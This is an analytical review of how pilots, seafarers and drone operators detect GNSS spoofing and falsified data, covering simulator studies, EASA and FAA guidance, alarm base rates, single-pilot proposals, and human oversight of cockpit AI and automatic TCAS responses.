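### Sixty-one seafarers in the Istanbul Strait

*Utilising EEG and eye-tracking in maritime GNSS spoofing incidents* (Kurt, Farag and colleagues, 2026), a study from Istanbul Technical University and several partners, tested 61 certificated seafarers on a simulated ship's bridge. One group received a routine briefing and the other a briefing on cyber threats. Participants then sailed through the Istanbul Strait, and the researchers spoofed the satellite position at a set time. Everyone made a single run, so extra practice cannot explain the gains in the group briefed on cyber threats.

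Scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) indicated that the cyber-briefed group was more vigilant (p = 0.027). That group also had lower stress and workload. Its members reported noticing odd behaviour in their equipment more often and being more suspicious of it (p = 0.006 and 0.004). They looked less at the main electronic display and did more to check it against independent sources. They scored higher on an overall performance index (p < 0.001), and a larger share made a safe passage.

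The gaze and performance results are the most persuasive. People who have just heard about spoofing may well report suspicion because they think the researchers expect it, but reporting suspicion would not by itself help them steer a ship safely through a strait. The p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation for the results, but they don't measure how much the briefing helped.

The result appears to conflict with the French-Israeli experiment, in which a self-study package made no clear difference, but eight crews were too few to rule out a benefit. A briefing may also work better than self-study. Neither study shows how long any benefit lasts, which matters because a pilot might face an attack ten months after an annual course.

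Kurt and colleagues spoofed the position for both groups, so they could not tell whether briefed seafarers would also distrust equipment that was working properly. This is a serious gap because the controller's warning in Munich seemed to help pilots under attack and hinder those who were not. Kurt and colleagues describe their evidence as the first from seafarers facing cyber-attacks in a simulator. However, *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions* (Santos Castro, 2022) had already compared Portuguese navy teams under normal, spoofed and jammed signals, but did not test a briefing.

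### How far does this carry over to pilots?

Ship crews may have more to gain from a briefing than airline pilots. Researchers at Georgia Tech (2026) found that many ships lack clear procedures for cyber incidents, and that mariners expected to improvise if their navigation behaved strangely. Airline pilots already practise losing their navigation computer and have checklists for it, so a briefing might add little to their existing plan.

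Pilots also have less time than a ship's crew. In one minute, a ship at 10 knots moves about 300 metres, while an airliner on approach at 130 knots moves about 4 kilometres. In a strait, the ship's crew can usually compare the display with the shore or a radar picture of it, but pilots in cloud have no such view. Controllers' situation differs even more from the pilots', because they watch data about aircraft that others are flying and can ask a pilot whether the data are right.

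A briefing probably changes where pilots look, as it did for seafarers. Both catch a false position by comparing it with a source that does not depend on satellites, so a briefing that prompts this comparison on a ship could plausibly prompt it in a cockpit. The size of the benefit at sea can't be applied to pilots. To measure it in pilots, researchers could repeat the Istanbul design with airline crews and add two groups, one briefed and one not, whose satellite position stays correct.

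### Binding rules and advice

European law requires airlines and pilots to report events that affect safety. It also requires airlines to tell the manufacturer about suspected spoofing and higher-risk jamming. Most of the rest is advice. The main European document is EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin revised in July. Every page is marked "Recommendations are not mandatory." EASA does not currently consider the interference an unsafe condition that would justify a mandatory directive, though it may issue one later.

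American guidance has a similar status. In a safety alert, the FAA (2024) stressed that pilots need to report interference to controllers in real time. It has since published a longer guide, which is neither formal policy nor regulation, as Beauchamp tells operators of Bombardier jets in *FAA Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Interference Resource Guide*. The version released in March includes suggested procedures and training recommendations, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2026). AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* reports that the guide describes signs of interference including time shifts, disagreements between positions and false terrain warnings.

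ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, mostly addresses governments, so its guidance affects pilots only if the state and the airline act on it. CANSO notes that an ICAO conference has issued recommendations on interference, and IATA urges states to apply the measures in ICAO's satellite navigation manual.

The advice to crews is fairly consistent. EASA wants airlines to make sure, before a flight into an affected area, that the backups work and do not rely on satellites, and to allow fuel for longer approaches and holding. IFALPA's *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025) adds that approaches at the destination and the alternate airport should not depend on satellites alone. It also recommends that crews consider in their briefing that a terrain warning may be false or may not come when the terrain is real.

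In flight, crews should compare the aircraft's position with ground beacons, compare satellite time with another clock, and watch the aircraft's own estimate of its position error. IATA recommends confirming the position with the controller before troubleshooting, which helps prevent a crew from resetting equipment while the aircraft is off course. If the aircraft can no longer navigate accurately enough on an approach in cloud, IFALPA considers it safe to fly a missed approach that does not need satellites. After the flight, the crew should record the interference in the technical log so that engineers can reset the systems, because the effects can last into the next flight.

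EASA has also included standard radio phrases. A crew can request a time check, or tell the controller that the aircraft is climbing because of a satellite-related terrain alarm and which level it is passing. The controller can then warn nearby traffic. Such a warning would have been useful in June 2024, when an airliner responding to a false alarm came within 600 feet of another's altitude.

EASA wants crews to understand the importance of promptly reporting any anomaly, but the specific instructions in its bulletin limit radio reports to events that are unexpected, may affect safety or require the controller's help. This limit keeps the frequency clear where spoofing is routine. It also means fewer reports from the places with the most spoofing, so statistics based on radio reports will miss more of it.

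The training advice is less demanding than the procedures. EASA recommends covering interference in recurrent ground training, which takes place in a classroom or on a computer. IATA suggests that airlines "consider" simulator sessions. An airline could therefore follow both recommendations without ever having its crews practise handling a false position.

Nearly all of this training and advice concerns satellite interference. According to EASA's *How are pilots prepared for the growing threat posed by cyber-attacks*, the agency was working in 2018 on adding cybersecurity to the pilots' academic syllabus. IFALPA has separate positions on satellite interference and cyber threats, and gives crews far more detailed advice on satellite interference. Comparing independent sources is useful against any false data, but nothing in the satellite procedures would lead a crew to question a load sheet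 or a rising fuel gauge.

A crew can revert to conventional navigation only if the ground beacons still work and the crew still practises using them. EASA's bulletin asks states to keep the beacons running as a backup, but a binding European law restricts most conventional navigation procedures from June 2030, except in contingencies and for landings in very poor visibility. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) concludes that the rule needs amending, partly because it would restrict ordinary ILS approaches.

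### When is an alarm worth believing?

EASA points out that no specific cockpit alert tells crews whether they are being jammed or spoofed. Whether pilots should believe such an alert would depend on the detector and also on the base rate, the share of flights that attackers affect:

share of alarms that are true = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

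We can also apply the earlier hypothetical detector, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, to routes with different base rates.

| Flights attacked | True alarms per 100,000 flights | False alarms per 100,000 flights | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 57 in 1,000 | 5,643 | 94 | 98% |
| 3 in 10 | 29,700 | 70 | over 99% |

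The same detector would be almost useless on the first route and excellent on the last. The third row uses IATA's 2025 rate of GPS signal losses, which are not attacks, so it only shows how the detector would perform if spoofing were that common. True alarms would begin to outnumber false ones when spoofing affects about one flight in 1,000. In Munich, nearly half of the controller's warnings would have had to be true for the apparent benefit to outweigh the apparent harm, so an alarm with similar effects would be worth fitting only on routes where spoofing is at least that common.

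As attacks become more common, a flight without an alarm is more likely to be under attack. On the worst route in the table, the detector misses 300 attacks per 100,000 flights, so about one in every 230 flights without an alarm is under attack. Crews on that route should keep checking the aircraft's position even when the detector gives no alarm.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per flight is also harder to achieve than it sounds. A device that tests the signal every second makes 7,200 tests on a two-hour flight. If the tests were independent, no more than about one test in seven million could give a false alarm.

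### Likelihood alarms and JASPER

An ordinary alarm sounds when the detector's score for how suspicious a signal looks passes a fixed threshold, so the pilot cannot tell a borderline case from an overwhelming one. A likelihood alarm has two or more levels that show how certain the threat is. Gontar and colleagues proposed a likelihood alarm that also names the affected system, so the crew might read that the aircraft's satellite position is probably false.

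Suppose the detector above gives either a strong or a weak alarm. The strong alarm catches 80% of attacks and is false on one clean flight in 100,000. The weak alarm catches another 19% and accounts for the remaining false alarms. If attackers affect one flight in 100,000, about 44% of strong alarms are true, compared with 0.2% of weak ones. A single on-off alarm would not show the pilot this difference. With two levels, a pilot could reasonably change to ground beacons after a strong alarm and make a quick comparison after a weak one.

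The probability that an alarm at a given level is true still depends on the location. Where attackers affect three flights in ten, even a weak alarm is true about 99% of the time. If a display labels alarms "possible" or "probable", either the display or the crew needs to take the location into account. EASA supports tablet programs that map recent interference along the route, which would give crews a rough base rate. The map would be least useful to the first crews to meet interference in a new area, such as those near Baghdad in September 2023.

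The European Space Agency (ESA) is funding a similar device. ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* describes add-on equipment for the Airbus A320 that informs the crew about jamming and spoofing without replacing the existing satellite receivers. The German manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS leads the project. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) supplies a prototype receiver that it has tested in flight, and Lufthansa, Eurowings and Condor advise on what would work in an airliner.

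The first phase, which began in September 2025, was meant to define the product and identify obstacles to certifying, making and selling it, not to test how pilots respond. The team presented its results on 22 October 2026, and the warnings will appear on the pilots' tablet, according to a Polish technology report, Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026). DLR has also built a tablet program, described in its *Cockpit Spoofing Alert App*, that rates in real time how trustworthy the navigation signals are. This is close to a likelihood alarm, although the short description does not give the levels or error rates.

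Keeping the device separate from the aircraft's systems should make it easier to install, but the navigation computer and the terrain warning system would go on using the false position, at least until the crew intervened. A tablet may also be a poor place for an urgent message, since the Florida pilots were better at catching conflicts when the tablet's information was more closely integrated into the instrument panel. JASPER covers only satellite signals, so it would not alert a crew to a false glideslope or load sheet.

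### Should airlines train pilots for attacks in particular?

One objection to training pilots for cyber-attacks is that attacks are rare. If attackers affected one flight in 100,000, a pilot who made 500 flights a year would face an attack about once every 200 years. Simulator time is also expensive, and an hour spent on false collision alerts can't be spent on engine failures or bad weather. Airlines train pilots for other emergencies that most will never face, but those have known symptoms and a tested response, which many attacks lack.

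The objection is weak for satellite interference on some routes. In Business Aviation Insider's *Pilot, OEM Share Best Practices to Fight GPS Spoofing Attacks*, a captain whose company often flies to the Middle East reported six to eight spoofing encounters on recent trips. The objection is much stronger for false load sheets, glideslopes and collision alerts, which few crews are known to have faced.

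Trained pilots might also start blaming attackers for ordinary faults. Eymoz and colleagues raised this concern, and the Malmö scores suggest it is realistic, at least among people who expect attacks and lose only points for a wrong guess. A pilot who blames an attacker for a real engine or fuel problem could waste the minutes needed to deal with it.

Supporters of broader training reply that skill with unexpected events helps in both situations. EASA already lets airlines replace part of their fixed exercises with evidence-based training, which aims to strengthen crews' general competencies. EASA expects the training to improve safety significantly. The captain in Business Aviation Insider gives similar advice from experience. The captain's company warns its pilots that they may miss other signs if they concentrate on the ones they expect, and the captain worries more about a position that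 drifts half a mile at a time than about one that jumps 200 miles.

The reply is partly convincing, but nobody has tested evidence-based training against falsified data. A pilot would know from general skill to compare two displays, but would not know from general skill alone that both depend on the same satellite receiver. Pilots need to learn those connections for their own aircraft type. This knowledge is useful even without an attack, because a faulty receiver causes errors on the same displays as a spoofed one.

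Airlines could train crews for both faults and false data in the same simulator session, without telling them which they will get. Instructors would assess whether the crew found a data source it could trust and flew by it. They could also count how often crews mistook an ordinary fault for an attack, which no training study has reported so far.

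## How far can a pilot be relied on to oversee automated aircraft systems?

Pilots can usefully check an automated system when they have information from another source and enough time to compare the two. If they see only what the system shows them, they are likely to accept its errors. The experiments therefore give more reason to rely on pilots to choose a safe course of action once they know something is wrong than to notice false data that triggers no warning. Some current proposals, for airliners with only one pilot awake and for artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation, depend on pilots noticing such data.

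### Five conditions for a human check

The experiments suggest five conditions under which a pilot can catch a false input and act on it.

| Condition | Result that tests it | Does the result support it? |
|---|---|---|
| An independent source of truth | Corrupted approach (German trials) | Yes. The chart did not depend on the falsified database. |
| Time to use that source | False glideslope (Oxford) | Yes, in fairly good weather. Nobody tested the same attack with less time. |
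| Authority to disconnect | False collision alerts (Oxford) | Partly. Disconnecting ended the disruption but also removed real protection. |
| A procedure to fall back on | Frozen FMS (German trials) | Yes, but with only two crews and an obvious failure. |
| Trust that matches reliability | Second terrain alarm (Oxford) | Partly. Pilots were right to distrust that alarm, but most would have ignored a genuine one too. |

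No team varied one of these conditions while keeping the others constant, so the list is an inference from several experiments. A crew can also stay safe without all five. For example, a crew that obeys a false terrain alarm and climbs away has not caught the error, but it usually comes to no harm.

The five conditions are not quite enough either. The crews flying to Bergamo had time to question their rising fuel gauges, but nothing prompted them to. A procedure therefore has to make pilots compare sources of information before they suspect anything, as well as tell them what to do afterwards.

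Even conditions that usually hold may not all hold at once. If each of the five were met on 90% of attacked flights, independently of the others, all five would be met on only about 59% (0.9⁵). In practice the conditions are connected. Cloud, for example, blocks the view of the runway and leaves a busy pilot less time to look for a substitute.

### Judgment in the cockpit or defences in the equipment?

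Supporters of relying on the pilot argue that a pilot can notice that a clearance makes no sense or that the runway is in the wrong place, even if the aircraft has no alert for it. AIA and ALPA call pilots and controllers the first line of detection because they have the best access to real-time data. US law also makes the captain the final authority on the operation of the aircraft, a responsibility the captain can hardly exercise without being able to find out what condition the aircraft is in.

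The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people can predict how a situation will develop, whereas an AI system may stop giving answers at the limits of the conditions it was built for, or produce a made-up answer without alerting the user. The association wants humans to remain the only decision-makers.

The opposing view is that a pilot who gets false data from the automated system cannot be an independent check on it, whatever the pilot's authority. Suppose the equipment and the pilot each miss one attack in ten. If they use separate information, about one attack in 100 will get past both. But if the pilot reads the same false position as the equipment, both may miss the same one in ten, and the pilot will catch no attacks that the equipment missed.

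On this view, defences belong in the equipment, which can compare sources continuously without fatigue. AIA and ALPA want the FMS to check satellite positions against inertial units, ground beacons and other sources, so that an attacker would have to falsify several at once. In 2022 they also reported that standards bodies were sorting spoofers into seven classes for a new type of satellite receiver. Manufacturers would have to address the first four, and the other three would be optional.

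However, equipment can compare sources badly. During real spoofing incidents, some flight computers rejected genuine beacons. A pilot could have identified the correct source by looking out of the window.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the pilot has information that the equipment lacks. The equipment should compare information that is already digital. On every one of the German flights, including the one on which the captain did not make the check, a computer could have compared the runway height in the navigation database with the height on the chart. The pilot can also see the ground and talk to a controller, which gives him information that current equipment mostly cannot get. The experiments favour relying on the equipment to defend against false data that triggers no warning. The case for relying on the pilot's judgment is much stronger once the crew knows it has a problem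 and must choose among several imperfect ways of landing.

### Drone operators with a camera and a map

The first condition is harder for a drone operator to meet, because the operator isn't aboard and knows only what arrives over the data link, including the drone's reported position and the picture from its camera.

Researchers at Duke University tested whether that picture is enough to reveal GPS spoofing. In their simulation (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018, *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*), operators supervised several drones at once, any of which might come under attack. The researchers examined whether operators could identify the attacks, whether looking for them interfered with the main task, and which kinds of landmark were useful.

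Human geo-location relies on people's skill at locating things by sight. The operator matches the ground in the camera picture to a place on the map, then compares that place with the position the drone reports. If the drone reports that it is over a road junction but the camera shows a lake, the reported position is probably false. The camera does not need GPS, so it gives the operator an independent way to check the position.

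Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019), in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, concluded that it is viable for people and automation to detect attacks together. They also analysed how the operators worked, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that uses a sequence of visible actions, such as an operator's inputs, to estimate the unseen states behind them and how likely a person is to move from one state to another. They found two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in correct detection, although an experiment can easily miss a modest difference. Their conclusion that joint detection is viable means that operators can contribute, but it does not show that they miss few attacks or seldom reject a genuine position.

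A rough calculation shows where the method should work. Suppose a drone flies at 300 metres with a camera that points straight down and has a 60-degree field of view:

width of ground in the picture = 2 × 300 m × tan 30° ≈ 346 m

The map and the picture show entirely different places if the false position jumps by two kilometres, but they still overlap for nearly six minutes if it drifts by one metre a second. The operator may be watching another drone for most of that time. Over water or uniform forest, the picture may not help at all.

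The best argument for keeping the operator involved is that some attacks stay hidden from software that compares a drone's sensors with one another (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). A camera picture gives the operator another source to check, which the attacker must also account for. But software can also match pictures to maps, so the operator's advantage may shrink as that software improves.

A remote operator's greatest weakness as an overseer is limited power to override the automation. A pilot on board who distrusts the autopilot can disconnect it and fly by hand, but an operator who recognises that a drone has been hijacked has to send the correction over the data link. If the attacker has also jammed the link, the operator may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to correct it.

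### One pilot awake, one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during part of a long cruise while the other sleeps. In a study commissioned by EASA, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined whether this could be as safe as today's flights, using two simulator experiments, interviews, a pilot survey and earlier research. They concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that it is. Their main concerns were detecting when the lone pilot is incapacitated, replacing the second pilot's cross-checks, and the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up.

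GPS spoofing has been cited as an example of the hardest kind of failure to detect, in which no alert sounds and the false data are within the normal range. Noticing it depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period. Pilots were bored, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The experiment had few participants, so the percentage is rough, but the result is worrying for a job that consists mostly of watching displays.

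As a safeguard under the proposal, the other pilot returns if the lone pilot meets a complex failure or has too much work. But this happens only after the lone pilot has noticed a problem, so it gives little protection against data that look normal. The manufacturers also plan equipment to monitor the pilot. It might detect closed eyes or a lack of response, but a pilot who is awake may still not have compared the satellite position with another source.

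Earlier research also suggests that a pilot woken to help can be groggy for up to 35 minutes, during which an airliner at 450 knots covers about 260 nautical miles. The study's own experiment found no effect on crews' performance after an interrupted rest, though crews found it hard to resume working as a team.

The returning pilot would then work out the state of the flight from the aircraft's displays. Rutten and colleagues suggest that text messages between controllers and the aircraft could help because they leave a written record, and that they may become a requirement for flying this way. This is sensible for ordinary misunderstandings, but it has a drawback when someone is deliberately deceiving the crew, because no other crew can overhear a false text. A pilot who catches up by reading false messages will make the same mistake as the pilot who received them.

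The sleeping pilot, if awake, would probably have added a good deal of protection against ordinary slips. In one of the experiments, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the second pilot returned. The benefit is less certain when the data are false, because both pilots rely on the same false position, though they can still share the work. Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that replaces cross-checking between two pilots, although they expect that equipment could take over some of it for predictable tasks.

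The result does not prove that the proposal is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the supporting systems, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. According to the trade publication AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA needs further research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot flights.

### What European AI rules expect of the human

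EASA is also writing rules for AI in aviation. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that these specifications prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. A second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation rules. In June 2026, EASA published a draft concept paper that goes further, covering operations in which the human is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Neither the 2025 proposal nor the concept paper is binding yet.

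The concept paper sorts AI by how much authority people give it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft, describes two new kinds of oversight for the highest level of authority. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, so catching a false input depends on that alert. In delegated oversight, a separate system replaces the human monitor, so catching a false input depends on that second system.

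| Level of AI | Role of the human | What has to happen for someone to catch a false input |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Makes every decision | The pilot judges the advice against information from another source. |
| 2: cooperation or collaboration | Oversees automatic actions and can override them | The pilot notices a wrong action in time to reverse it. |
| 3A: advanced automation with a human safeguard | Steps in when alerted | The AI recognises that something is wrong and raises an alert. |
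| 3B: advanced automation without a human | None | A separate oversight system uses data that the attacker has not falsified. |

Even at Level 1, which looks the safest, a pilot can make every decision and still be deceived. If an AI assistant recommends a route based on a false position, and the pilot checks the route on a map that uses the same position, the recommendation will look correct. Letting only humans decide, as the European Cockpit Association demands, would not prevent this.

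Remote oversight at Level 3A is the most doubtful protection against spoofing, because a system that accepts a false position will not alert the person who is supposed to intervene. Remote oversight could work well for failures that the system can recognise, such as a lost signal, but it would need a separate detector to catch false data that the system accepts.

Defining the conditions the AI is designed for will not close this gap. EASA says in Halldale's article that its proposals address how AI behaves when it receives data from outside those conditions. That should help when the data show an impossible speed or altitude, but a false position 20 miles from the aircraft's real one is plausible and would look like ordinary data.

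In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" to guarantee a check on the system, and that people may trust it too much or too little. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations, and how they will detect cyber threats once the system is in service.

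The AI Act has similar aims. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override a high-risk AI system, and be aware that they may rely on it too much. These requirements cover authority and trust fairly well. But a person who can interpret an output may still have no independent source to compare it with, and an override is useful only if the person has time to decide.

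*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, sets a stricter test for oversight. A person counts as an overseer only if they have been systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and can do so consciously and in a way that substantially reduces the risk. By that standard, a pilot who has an override button but sees only false data is not an overseer.

Authorities could use simulator experiments to examine their question about a realistic human role. An applicant would give the system false inputs without telling the pilots and count how often they caught the error. AIA and ALPA recommend similar tests for aircraft in general. They recommend testing how the complete aircraft responds to a spoofed satellite signal and including pilots with different levels of experience.

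There is probably time to do it. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's article that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. But companies are already demonstrating AI systems for the cockpit, and EASA is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026).

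### When the autopilot obeys a false alert

On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can already follow a TCAS resolution advisory by itself. All A350s and A380s have this function, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. The proposal for a lone pilot in the cruise assumes the aircraft has such a system and the pilot only monitors it.

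The case for automation is that pilots often respond incorrectly to genuine advisories. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a 2021 study by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in which crews responded correctly in only 58.7% of cases. In another 29.8%, they changed the flight path but not as required. Nearly all pilots in the Oxford experiment obeyed while the system was on full alerts, but the two findings are compatible because a pilot can obey an advisory and still climb too slowly or too steeply. SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, also finds that pilots' responses often do not exactly match those TCAS is designed for, which reduces its safety benefit.

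An autopilot that obeys every advisory will obey false ones too. Whether that is a good trade depends on how many advisories are genuine. Let *q* be the share that are genuine, *L* the average loss when a crew mishandles a genuine one, and *C* the cost of a needless manoeuvre. If pilots cannot tell the two kinds apart, they will follow both equally often, and automation is better when:

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *C*, or *q* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

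If mishandling a genuine advisory is on average 1,000 times as harmful as a needless manoeuvre, automation is better as long as more than about one advisory in 1,000 is genuine. The ratio is invented, but a mid-air collision is so much worse than an unnecessary climb that the conclusion probably holds for the first advisory on an ordinary flight.

Taking away the choice at that point also does little harm, because the pilot has no time to use it well. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* (2014) gives pilots five seconds to begin the manoeuvre and two and a half to respond if the order changes, which is too little time to ask a controller whether the other aircraft exists.

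Automation may reduce the harm from a false advisory. Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) explains that the autopilot keeps the crew from overreacting or reacting incorrectly. A measured climb is safer for the cabin and for nearby aircraft than an abrupt one by a startled pilot. Automation would also make the aircraft's response more predictable to an attacker, but the Oxford pilots were already very predictable at first.

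When false advisories keep coming, *q* falls close to zero and obeying the next one is probably a mistake, but the autopilot will keep obeying unless someone intervenes. By then the pilot has had several minutes to look outside and ask the controller, and may well have information that the equipment lacks. The useful decision for the pilot is therefore whether to let the system keep acting, which can be made over minutes, rather than whether to obey a particular advisory, which must be made in seconds.

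To oversee an automatic response to an alert, the pilot needs to be able to switch it off. IFALPA wants pilots to be able to disengage the autopilot before or during the manoeuvre, and wants the system to warn them before it changes the flight path. It also wants the automatic response blocked below 1,500 feet above the ground, to prevent needless manoeuvres during take-off and landing. With that limit, the autopilot would not have reacted to the false alert that one crew received at about 1,200 feet near Washington in 2025.

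Pilots can still choose to fly the manoeuvre by hand with the Airbus function. Ideally, they would stop the automatic manoeuvres but keep the traffic advisories, though it isn't clear that they would do so at the right time. An autopilot that handles each false advisory smoothly gives the pilot less work and less reason to turn TCAS down. This could preserve the protection for longer, or it could let the aircraft make many more needless climbs and descents before anyone intervenes. None of the five simulator teams compared automatic with manual responses to false alerts.
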